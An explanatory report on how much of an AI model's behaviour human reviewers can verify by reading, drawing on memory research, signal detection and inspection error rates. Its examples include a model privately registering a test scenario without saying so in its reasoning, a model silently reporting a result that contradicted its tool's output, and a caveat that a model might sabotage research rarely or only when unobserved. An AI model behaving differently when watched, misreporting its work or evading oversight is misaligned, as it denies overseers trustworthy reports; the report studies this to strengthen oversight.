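# How much of an AI model's behavior a human overseer can verify by looking

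## What does it mean to verify a model's behavior by looking?

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls these two parts monitoring and intervention, and describes oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system for a given task. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In practice, much of the monitoring is reading. A person looks at something a model produced, or at a description of what went on inside the model, and decides whether the model behaved as it should. In this report, "reviewer" means that person, and "fault" means whatever the reviewer is meant to catch, whether an error, a false explanation or an unwanted behavior.

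One such reading task comes from a safety test run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a simulated office, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and that he is having an affair. The test checks whether the model blackmails him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 did not. The reasoning the model wrote beforehand never mentioned the possibility of a test, but a tool that translates the model's internal state into English produced the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A reviewer given the transcript, the reasoning and the tool's output has to say whether the model acted properly.

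### What there is to read

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, one is picked, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The model computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. At any one layer, its state at a given token is a long list of numbers called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the research paper, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, in that they carry the information but nobody can read them directly.

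So reviewers instead read answers, reasoning text and interpretability outputs. Answers here include actions, such as running code or sending an email. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that many models write before answering. An interpretability output is anything a tool produces to show a person what happens inside a model. It may be a label on a feature (a pattern that a tool isolates in the activations) or an attribution graph (a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt). The English sentence in the blackmail case came from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone.

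A reviewer reads answers and reasoning text as the model wrote them, but interpretability outputs come from a separate tool that introduces its own errors. In the autoencoder's case, that tool is also a language model.

### Three questions that reading might settle

A reviewer might want to know whether the answer is right, whether an explanation of the answer is faithful, or whether the model will behave the same way on inputs nobody has looked at. These questions are easy to confuse because a reviewer often reads the same pages for all three.

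The easiest thing for an overseer to verify is whether an answer is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification as determining whether a candidate answer is correct, and uses a maze as an example. If an AI system reports only that a path runs from the entrance to the exit, a skeptic would have to solve the maze to check. If the system also highlights the path, the skeptic can trace it in a few seconds. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, the skeptic learns that this path fails, but not whether another exists. The paper also points out that many tasks offer nothing like a path to trace. For example, a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can list the factors that weighed most in its prediction, but the list does not let anyone check whether the prediction is correct.

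A reviewer verifies a claim by tracing each step, rerunning the code or looking up the citation. If the reviewer only reads a tidy argument and sees nothing wrong with it, they have found it plausible but haven't verified it.

An explanation is faithful when it matches what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use an invented example to separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds. In the example, a tool highlights the words that supposedly drove a model's decision. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People using the tool would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model decided. An explanation can therefore help people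 judge an answer without being faithful. The maze is a similar but more benign case. The highlighted path shows that the answer is right however the system found it, which is why Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to someone deciding a single case.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Taken literally, this seems a little too strong. A reader who finds reasoning text that cites a file the model never opened has caught an unfaithful explanation just by comparing two documents. But reading can hardly ever establish that an explanation *is* faithful. That takes an experiment, such as deleting the words that supposedly mattered and seeing whether the decision changes. Even these experiments are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language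 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to pass every such test, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

The remaining behavior, on inputs nobody has examined, is hard to verify for a different reason. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 4.6 for willingness to sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes the Institute's caveats that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught or for some other trigger. Reading the available transcripts more carefully can't rule these possibilities out, because the evidence would be in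 other transcripts.

In the blackmail transcript, the model's answer was right on the point the test was built to check: the model did not blackmail anyone. That does not show whether its reasoning text was faithful. If the tool's sentence is accurate, the reasoning text left out something the model had registered about its situation. But the sentence may be inaccurate, because natural language autoencoders sometimes invent things. Anthropic gives the example of an explanation that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. A reviewer can catch that kind of invention by checking the prompt, but has no equivalent document for checking a claim about what the model was thinking.

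If the reviewer could establish that the tool's sentence was accurate, they would know that the model behaved well while representing its situation as a setup. That is weak evidence about how a model behaves when it takes the situation to be real. If instead the reasoning text was complete and the tool was wrong, the result is more reassuring, but it still covers only one transcript.

Even whether an answer counts as correct can depend on what the reviewer checks it against. In another case from the same model's testing, a user asked for the result of a simple calculation and told the model to use a code tool. The correct result was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although it had instructions to report results accurately. A reviewer would pass this answer after checking the arithmetic but fail it after comparing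 it with the tool's log.

The interpretability outputs did not settle the matter quickly either. Anthropic's researchers first found active features related to bugs and deception, and began to wonder whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. An attribution graph then suggested that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output when the model wrote its answer. But features related to deception did become active after the model had given the number, and an interpretability tool that produces text, applied at that point, described a deceptive response in progress. The researchers think the model repeated its own earlier answer and only then registered the mismatch, and they may well be right. But each output was readable and plausible, and someone who stopped after the first set of features would have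 reached a more sinister explanation.

### Scoring a reviewer

To measure how well people do this kind of work, an experimenter has to score each judgment against the correct answer, called the ground truth. Each judgment has one of four outcomes. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and overlooking one is a miss. Reporting a fault in a sound item is a false alarm, and passing a sound item is a correct rejection. The example below uses invented numbers for 100 items, 10 of which have a fault.

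| | 10 items with a fault | 90 items without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports a fault | 7 hits | 9 false alarms |
| Reviewer reports no fault | 3 misses | 81 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of faults that the reviewer reports, here 7 of 10, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free items that the reviewer reports as faulty, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of all items that contain a fault, here 10 of 100, or 10%.

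The reviewer judged 88 of the 100 items correctly, but a person who approved everything without reading would have scored 90. When most items are sound, we learn very little from the percentage of correct judgments and have to consider the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately.

Coverage is the share of all items that a reviewer looks at. In the table it is 100%. When coverage is low, even a careful reviewer can miss nearly all faults, because the expected share of faults caught is coverage times hit rate. If the same 100 items were a random sample from 1,000, coverage would be 10% and the expected share caught would be 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%.

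Hit rates alone can also mislead, because a reviewer can raise them by flagging more items. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill at detecting something from readiness to report it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that the theory applies wherever someone must tell two types of stimuli apart, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who look for errors in AI outputs. The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault. Faulty items give more on average, but the ranges for faulty and sound items overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart these ranges lie, and so how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones. The reviewer reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion,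 and reports faults more readily when it is lower.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (read "d-prime"). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' own decisions about when to act, gives the standard formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the reviewer in the table, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. A reviewer who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero.

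If the same reviewer becomes more suspicious and reports 9 of the 10 faults along with 27 of the 90 sound items, the hit rate rises to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 30%, but d′ is still about 1.8. The reviewer has only lowered the threshold for reporting a fault and is no better at telling faults from sound items. The lower threshold produces two more hits and 18 more false alarms, which is sometimes worthwhile. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people shift their threshold according to what hits and false alarms are worth to them, and a missed act of sabotage may do far more harm than an hour spent on a false alarm. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for faulty and sound items, which is only roughly true of real tasks.

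### Borrowing from factories, clinics and laboratories

Researchers have studied visual inspection in factories, at airport checkpoints and in hospitals since the early twentieth century. But Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions under which human oversight of AI works are still poorly understood. That is one reason to use the measurements from visual inspection, including how often trained inspectors miss defects.

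The tasks are also similar. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues (2017), treats search and decision as the two hardest steps of inspection. The inspector has to find a suspicious spot and then judge whether it counts as a defect. Someone reading a long transcript has to do both. Drury regards all auditing as inspection applied to systems. Psychology laboratories can control how much a person must remember, how often a target appears and how long the session lasts, which workplaces can rarely do.

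The resemblance is weakest in how a fault is defined. A machined part comes with a drawing and a tolerance, so two inspectors who disagree can measure it. See and colleagues advise that inspection specifications give clear criteria for accepting or rejecting an item. With AI outputs, someone often has to choose the criteria first. Langer and colleagues point out that a reviewer cannot detect unfairness until somebody has chosen a standard of fairness. For a model's inner state, there is often no standard to choose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot check their tool's reports that a model suspects it is being tested against ground truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Without ground truth, an experimenter cannot fill in the table above or measure the reviewer's hit rate.

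Researchers can partly get around this by planting the fault themselves. They can train a model to pursue a hidden objective and then see whether an investigator finds it. The scores measure how well investigators find planted faults. Applying them to faults that arose by accident requires assuming that those faults are similar enough to the planted ones.

Unlike a bearing, a model may also behave differently in what it registers as a test. A sample of parts from one machine reveals something about the batch because the parts resemble one another, but users' prompts vary so much that an untested one may be unlike anything in the sample. Inspectors' working conditions matter too. Ann Speed's research team, which studies airport baggage screeners, built an imitation of the X-ray system and installed it at real checkpoints so that the experiment would include the noise and bustle.

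Someone reviewing a model has some advantages over an inspector on a production line. The inspector may get only a few seconds per part, while the reviewer can search the transcript, run the code, or change one sentence of the prompt and try again. Inspection figures are therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound for AI review. They should carry over best to faults with a public definition, such as a bug, an invented citation or a tool result of 492 reported as 491, and are closer to an analogy when the fault is a hidden motive.

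## How much can a person read and hold in mind at once?

A reviewer can only catch faults in material they have read, and many faults show up only when the reviewer compares two or three facts. In the calculator case, someone had to connect the 492 in the tool's log, the 491 in the reply and the instruction to report results accurately. Psychologists have measured reading speed and how many facts people can hold and relate at once. Three facts are easy enough, but difficulties start only slightly above that number.

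### Reading speed

Textbooks often put normal reading speed at 300 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and got a lower figure, 238 words a minute for adults silently reading English non-fiction. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. The participants were mainly university students reading their native language, and people reading a second language are slower. Long words also slow readers down, so Brysbaert suggests a correction:

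expected words per minute = 238 × 4.6 / average word length in letters

His own article averages 5.1 letters a word, so the formula gives a reading speed of 215 words a minute. The formula is for ordinary prose, and I would not trust it for code or logs.

These are speeds for reading to understand or enjoy a text. Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading, which is closer to a reviewer's job, but he describes some old speed tests in which students had to mark one awkward word in each short paragraph. They read sixth-grade text at slightly over 300 words a minute. On college-level paragraphs, where the awkward word was harder to notice, they averaged 212 on one test and between 130 and 154 on another. These speeds probably overestimate a reviewer's, because the students knew that every paragraph contained exactly one awkward word.

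Reading to remember is slower still, at about 100 words a minute or less. Readers spend much of the extra time returning to earlier passages. In one eye-tracking experiment that Brysbaert cites, people who went back to passages that introduced or summarized a topic wrote the best summaries (83% correct), while those who read slowly from beginning to end wrote the worst (66%). Telling a reviewer to slow down may therefore achieve little unless they use the time to compare passages.

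At these speeds, a reader would need about 42 minutes to follow what happened in a 10,000-word transcript, 65 to 77 minutes at the pace of the harder awkward-word test, and 100 minutes to be able to recall it afterwards. These estimates assume that the reader is paying attention. When experimenters interrupted people reading difficult passages, the readers reported that their minds had wandered during 42% of the sentences.

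A reviewer can go much faster by scanning for a particular word, but then they largely stop processing meaning. If they scan for "delete", they will find a deletion command that contains the word, but they won't learn from the scan that the model deleted the wrong file.

### From seven items to four chunks

To compare facts from different parts of a text, a reader has to keep them in working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold active while thinking. The best-known estimate of its size comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956): people who hear a list of unrelated items once can repeat back about seven of them. In the experiments Miller describes, the number ranged from about nine for binary digits to about five for one-syllable words.

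Miller found that the number of items a person can hold in working memory depends little on the content of each item. He measured content in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people who can repeat seven digits would manage only two or three such words, but they manage five. Miller concluded that working memory holds a roughly constant number of chunks, where a chunk is a group of details that a person has learned to treat as one unit.

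Few people can repeat the 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 after hearing them once. Someone who has learned to translate each group of three into a single digit hears 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6 and has only six chunks to remember. The psychologist Sidney Smith practiced such schemes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. He could already remember 12 of the translated digits, and repeating the 40 binary digits required no more chunks than that. Practice had increased how much each chunk contained. Volunteers who studied the same schemes for five or ten minutes improved less than Smith had expected, apparently because they were still translating one group when the next arrived.

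Expertise works in much the same way. Miller's example is a telegraph operator, who first hears separate dots and dashes, then letters, then words and phrases. An experienced programmer may take in a familiar 20-line routine as one chunk. The risk is that the programmer will remember the standard routine rather than the slightly altered one on the screen. Miller describes a similar error in eyewitnesses, who remember their own description of an event and later fill in details that fit it.

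Miller suspected that the number seven appeared in several kinds of experiment by coincidence. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, regards seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argues from a wide range of data that the real limit is three to five chunks. Silent rehearsal explains part of the difference. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words learned beforehand, so learning the pairs roughly doubled the number of words they recalled.

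The limit also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* lists limits of about eight digits, four or five colors, and one or two shaded cubes. Researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the underlying resource, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) explains. I think three to five items is a sensible working figure for a reviewer, who usually has to reason about the facts rather than recite them.

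### Relating several variables

Remembering four facts is easier than working out how each one changes the effect of the others. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested the second ability with statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In an invented example, fertilizer might increase a tomato crop more in sun than in shade. If that difference is larger in clay than in sand, the interaction is three-way. If the effect of soil on that difference also depends on watering, the interaction is four-way. With two values per variable, a bar graph needs 8 bars to show a three-way interaction, 16 for a four-way one and 32 for a five-way one.

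The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) describes an experiment in which 30 academics had to complete descriptions of interactions between variables to match bar graphs. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell as well, and on the four-way problems they made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process together.

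The experiment used interactions because people usually split complicated problems into simple steps, which hides the limit on how much they can hold in mind at once. An interaction is hard to split. For example, nobody can describe what fertilizer does to tomatoes without mentioning sun, soil and water, because each of these changes the effect. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a reply by Halford's group to critics of the theory behind the experiment, gives a smaller example with three people. "John is smarter than Stan" means John could be first or second, and "Tom is smarter than John" means he could be second or third. A reader has to consider both statements together to work out that John is second.

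By contrast, a person can rank five people from a pile of such statements without considering more than three names at once. People get overloaded when they must relate too much in a single step, and the total amount of information in the task matters much less. Halford told the university that people could not understand a five-dimensional world, which seems to me to go too far. Mathematicians routinely work with five dimensions, using algebra rather than trying to picture the whole space.

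Halford also warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and so make the wrong decision. A reviewer who did this might consider only three of five relevant variables, and nobody could tell from the verdict that two were left out.

Sometimes the limit is lower than four. *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph* (Boger and Franconeri, 2024) summarizes earlier work in which people could remember which feature belonged to which location or moving object for only one or two at a time. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) found a related weakness: as lists of words grew longer, people increasingly confused the correct word with others from the same list, but very rarely with words that were not on it. They remembered the words but lost track of where each one belonged. A reviewer could similarly remember that a model backed up one file and deleted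 another, but mix up which file was which.

In Boger and Franconeri's experiments, people looked for 15 seconds at a bar graph, usually with only four bars, that showed something absurd. One graph showed a phone battery lasting longer on video calls than on audio calls. When the two relevant bars were apart, 58% of viewers missed this, compared with 32% when the bars were next to each other. Another graph showed a child getting shorter between the ages of 10 and 12. In a small follow-up with 20 people per graph, 44% missed this when the bars were apart, and nobody did when they were next to each other. Four bars allow six pairwise comparisons, and viewers mostly made the ones the layout encouraged.

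The viewers were looking for interesting patterns and had no warning that anything might be wrong. A reviewer with more time and a specific suspicion should do better. But unlike Halford's academics, who noticed that they were struggling, the viewers had no reason to think they had missed anything.

### The estimate of 10 bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) measure human performance in bits per second. They count the outcomes a person could have produced in a task, convert that count into bits and divide by the time taken. For example, a Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so a person who memorizes one arrangement has taken in about 65 bits. The table shows four of their calculations, the last three of which come from competition performances.

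| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 characters, about 1 bit each | 1 second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

A typed character carries only about one bit of information because English is predictable. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Zheng and Meister use the same method to estimate that experts play the video game StarCraft at about 10 bits per second and Tetris at about 7.

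Neith explains in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that the estimate comes from existing studies and records rather than new experiments. It is also rougher than the headline figure suggests. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure contested and cites other estimates of about 35 bits per second for speech and 52 for cognition. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei considers the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but expects much higher rates if researchers include unconscious processes such as walking. Meister accepts that the estimate mostly covers conscious activity, but knows of no proven case of faster unconscious learning or responding.

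Two other doubts concern the choice of tasks. The economist Colin Camerer suspects that experiments can't easily show everything the brain can do, and would like researchers to measure much more complicated skills. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that every existing estimate comes from people using their natural bodies in tasks with fixed rules.

Reviewing is a conscious task, so the objection about walking matters little here. Whether people take in 10 or 50 bits per second also matters little to whether someone could read a model's activations directly. Suppose one activation is a list of 4,000 8-bit numbers, or 32,000 bits. Reading it would take about 53 minutes at 10 bits per second and 11 minutes at 50. That covers only one token at one layer, and the reader still wouldn't know what the numbers meant.

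The estimate is much less useful for predicting how long a review will take, because a verdict of "fault" or "no fault" carries at most one bit whether the reviewer took a second or a week to reach it.

### Checking a diagram of 12 components

In this invented example, a diagram shows 12 components of a system, each on or off, with arrows between them. According to the caption, the output depends on five components, A to E, and is on whenever an odd number of them are on. The reader has to decide whether the diagram and caption are right, and can switch components on or off and watch the output. I assume each check takes half a minute.

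Twelve components form 66 pairs, so at 30 seconds each, the reader can examine every pair in 33 minutes. For each pair, the reader asks whether an arrow should connect the two components and whether it points the right way. Each check involves only two components and can reveal faults such as a missing or reversed arrow.

Suppose a system has five settings, A to E, and its output is on when an odd number of them are on. A reader who looks at the settings only two at a time cannot establish this rule. When A and B are both on, the output is on for four of the eight possible combinations of C, D and E. The same is true when only one of them is on or both are off, and it is true of every other pair. The reader would find the output on half the time in every case, as if it were random. Even someone who knows four of the settings cannot predict the output without the fifth.

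Writing the combinations down solves this problem. Five on-off components have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the reader can write each one on its own row, try it and record the result. This takes 16 minutes and requires holding only one row in mind at a time, but it assumes that the other seven components have no effect. Checking that too means trying all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, which would take 34 hours.

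A script could try all 4,096 combinations almost at once. The reader would have to write it and check that it tests what the caption claims, which might take an hour, and would then be relying on the script rather than on their own inspection. Even a script would be too slow for 60 components. At a million combinations a second, it would need more than 36,000 years to try them all.

Decomposition can make checking much faster if the system allows it. Suppose the odd-number rule is built as a chain of stages, where the first combines A with B, the second combines that result with C, and so on. Each stage has two inputs and therefore four combinations, so the reader can check all four stages in 16 rows, or eight minutes. Sixty components chained this way would need 59 stages and 236 rows, or about two hours. This works only if each stage affects the next through its result alone, which the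 reader also has to check.

Finding the steps to solve a problem can be harder than carrying them out. Halford's group illustrates this with a puzzle: if Friday is five days after the day before yesterday, what day is tomorrow? If Sunday is day 1, the puzzle becomes the equation x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, where x is tomorrow. Most people can solve the equation one operation at a time and get 4, or Wednesday. The puzzle in words is much harder because the solver must understand how all the parts fit together before choosing the steps. A reviewer can avoid that work by accepting someone else's breakdown of the problem, but must then trust that it leaves nothing out.

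### How people verify very large structures

Mathematicians check proofs that run to hundreds of pages, and engineers approve aircraft with more parts than anyone could remember, so a limit of about four variables may seem to matter little in practice.

Mathematicians and engineers work much like the reader checking the chain. They can handle an enormous structure as long as each step is small. A line in a proof usually follows from a few earlier lines. Once mathematicians have proved an intermediate result, they name it and use it as a single chunk without rechecking its proof. Engineers test a pump against its specification and afterwards think mainly about what goes in and what comes out.

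Checking a system one part at a time only works if the parts behave the same together as they do alone. A proved result remains true wherever a mathematician uses it, but a pump that passed its test may behave differently once it shares a power supply with 11 other devices. An engineer who has approved every part separately has therefore not yet verified the combination. Good engineers design systems to limit such effects, then test the assembled machine for the ones they failed to prevent.

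Nobody designs the internal steps of a trained language model for review, so whether they divide into pieces that a person can check separately is an empirical question, and this may well differ from one behavior to another. Reviewers have more control over written answers because they can ask the model for numbered steps, each with its own test. This makes the answer easier to verify but longer. If a 500-word answer grows to 3,000 words, just reading it at Brysbaert's average speed takes almost 13 minutes instead of two.

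## How often do trained inspectors and reviewers miss faults?

A reviewer who reads all 3,000 words of an answer can still overlook the fault in it. Inspectors in factories and hangars also miss faults, and researchers have measured how often. Error rates for most inspection tasks are usually 20% to 30%, a range See and colleagues take from Drury and Fox (1975). The lowest rate they give, one error in 1,000, applies mainly to very simple tasks in which the inspector only accepts or rejects an item. In manufacturing, misses are much more common than false alarms.

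On some tasks, inspectors do considerably worse than the usual figure. In liquid penetrant testing, where a liquid seeps into surface cracks and makes them easier to see, inspectors detect only around half of the defects, according to See and colleagues. Leach and Morris (1998), in *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater*, found an error rate of 47% when inspectors examined welds by eye and 24% when they used magnetic particles to reveal cracks.

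### Weapons parts and a Boeing 737

Interpreting an error rate also requires knowing how many errors were misses and how many were false alarms. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons program check 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones.

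The parts were small foil tabs, and the defects included tears, creases, fingerprints and misaligned foil. According to See's earlier project slides, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), the inspectors had to have at least a year's experience and trained for the experiment until they reached 90% accuracy. They then spent about a minute inspecting each tab. In the preliminary results, accuracy ranged from roughly 10% for one type of defect to 90% for another, so the overall hit rate would be a poor estimate for any particular defect.

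The hit and false-alarm rates together give a d′ of about 1.4. Signal detection theory predicts that if the same inspectors had rejected parts less readily, scrapping only 5% of the good ones, they would have caught about 41% of the defective ones. Much of the 85% hit rate therefore came from a willingness to scrap good parts.

The experiment also tested a limited form of double-checking. After judging 100 tabs, each inspector judged 40 more that an earlier inspector had rated with low or medium confidence. The full analysis found this neither effective nor efficient, although See's early impression was that it might help. One plausible reason is that an inspector who never notices a tear has no cause to feel unsure about the tab, so a second inspector would not see it.

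The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran a more realistic test on a retired Boeing 737, described in its *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Twelve working inspectors from four airlines each had two days to examine nine areas of the aircraft and a row of test panels, which imitated a riveted fuselage joint and had cracks of known length. One task inside the aircraft included checking 98 tie-clips (small structural fittings), 24 of which were cracked. The table gives hit rates calculated from the FAA's counts.

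| Faults | Lowest inspector | Average | Highest inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 cracks in the test panels | 19% | 46% | 66% |
| 24 cracked tie-clips | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 64 flaws across the aircraft | 16% | 41% | 53% |

The last row probably overstates the inspectors' hit rate, because most of the 64 flaws were listed only because at least one of the 12 inspectors found them. Thirteen were found by only one inspector each, and just one, a frame broken in two, was found by all 12. But the FAA notes that many of the cracks were smaller than those airlines rely on finding when they schedule inspections. A low hit rate here therefore doesn't mean that the aircraft would have been unsafe to fly.

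Inspectors wrongly reported cracks at only about 3% of the crack-free places on the panels, and many said they would have ordered an electrical test before asking for a repair. Some of the gap between their 46% hit rate and the 85% in See's experiment may therefore reflect caution about reporting rather than weaker eyesight or skill.

Inspectors also differed in skill. One found 73 of the panel cracks and made 40 false calls, while another found 69 and made two. Their hit rates are nearly the same, but d′ is about 1.6 for the first and 2.8 for the second.

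Inspectors who did well on one task did not always do well on another. The inspector who found the most cracks in the panels found the fewest flaws on the aircraft, and the one who found the fewest cracks in the panels tied for the most flaws found on the aircraft. The FAA offers partial explanations for both results. The first inspector disliked bending down and stayed too far from the surfaces. The second probably expected cracks to look different from the ones in the panels. Wenner and Spencer, in *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, later tested 42 inspectors on a Boeing 737 and again found wide differences in how long they took and how much they detected.

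A test that qualifies human overseers on one kind of fault may not identify those who are good at catching another kind. With only a dozen reviewers, even a large improvement could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The FAA calculated that a second group of 12 inspectors would need a typical detectable crack length at least 27% shorter than the first group's for the difference to be statistically significant, even at a fairly lenient threshold.

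### Finding a fault, then judging it

An inspector can miss a crack by never looking at it, or by looking at it and taking it for a scratch. Colin Drury, an industrial engineer, built a model in the 1970s that treats these as separate stages. In its simplest form, the probability of a hit is:

P(hit) = (1 − e^(−t/T)) × P(judged a fault once found)

Here t is the time the inspector spends searching and T is the average time it takes to find the fault. The first part of the formula is the chance that the inspector has found the fault by time t, and the second is the chance that the inspector recognizes it as a fault.

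The exponential comes from assuming that people search at random. Suppose an item has 100 places where a fault might be, and the inspector glances at a random one each time without remembering which ones are done. After 100 glances, the chance of never having looked at the faulty place is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An inspector who went through the places in order would have looked at all of them in 100 glances. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger note in *Two-component model of security inspection* that the random-search model usually fits inspection data well. Even the FAA's inspectors who followed a fixed pattern sometimes lost their place after stopping to mark an obvious flaw.

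In an invented example, a reviewer takes 10 minutes on average to find a fault in a long transcript and recognizes 90% of the faults they find. The chance of finding the fault within 10 minutes is 63%, so the hit rate is 0.63 × 0.90, or 57%. After 20 minutes, the chance of finding it is 86% and the hit rate is 78%. Another 10 minutes would add only eight percentage points, and the hit rate could not exceed 90% however long the reviewer spent.

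Deciding takes time as well. In *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, Koller, Drury and Schwaninger use a fuller formula that subtracts the time spent on recognition, decision and response from t. If the reviewer in the example spends two of the first 10 minutes on these steps, the hit rate after 10 minutes falls from 57% to 50%.

The model describes airport screening fairly well. Ghylin and colleagues fitted it to 416 screeners who looked for bombs in 40 X-ray images of bags, and it explained about 80% of the variation in the timing of their detections. It explained about 96% in Koller and colleagues' larger set of images, which also included guns and knives. Both papers support the shape of the curve, but readers can't work out how many bombs the screeners missed because the detection rates are multiplied by an arbitrary constant for security reasons.

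Most of the aircraft inspectors were worse at finding cracks than at judging them. The FAA's researchers watched videos of the panel inspections and counted a crack as found if the inspector paused there and moved their head or flashlight for a better look. On this measure, the 11 inspectors with usable videos found 52% of the cracks on average and correctly judged 84% of those they found. So roughly 85% of the misses were failures to find the crack. The true share may be somewhat lower, since an inspector who looked at a crack and dismissed it without pausing would count as not having found it.

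The time an inspector took on the panels did not predict how well they did, although more time should help with failures of this kind. The slowest inspector found 57 cracks in 95 minutes, while another found 69 in 30 minutes. In the model, T seems to vary so much between people that a slow inspector may still have searched less thoroughly than a fast one. On the tie-clips, inspectors who took longer over the whole set of tasks tended to find more.

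Inspectors can also notice a sign of a fault and misjudge it. In 2018 the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan discovered a leak from a crack that had been growing for 12 years. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) reports that the crack was visible in the recorded ultrasound data. Analysts had attributed the signal to the shape of the part because they believed that a crack could not form on the inner surface. They also compared each scan mainly with the most recent one, which hid the slow growth, and relied on earlier reports that the signal was harmless.

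The analysts at Palisades had already found the signal, so more searching would not have helped. They needed a correct idea of which faults were possible and a comparison with much older scans. A reviewer who notices a strange line in a transcript and dismisses it as a known harmless quirk makes the same kind of mistake.

### Why radiologists can be wrong 4% of the time and miss 30% of abnormal films

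Sanquist and Harrison cite a 1959 study by Garland in which experienced radiologists missed 30% of the abnormal chest X-rays and wrongly reported 2% of the normal ones as abnormal. They also cite an estimate that errors occur in 3.5% to 4% of all imaging studies, which appears far lower than the error rates in inspection.

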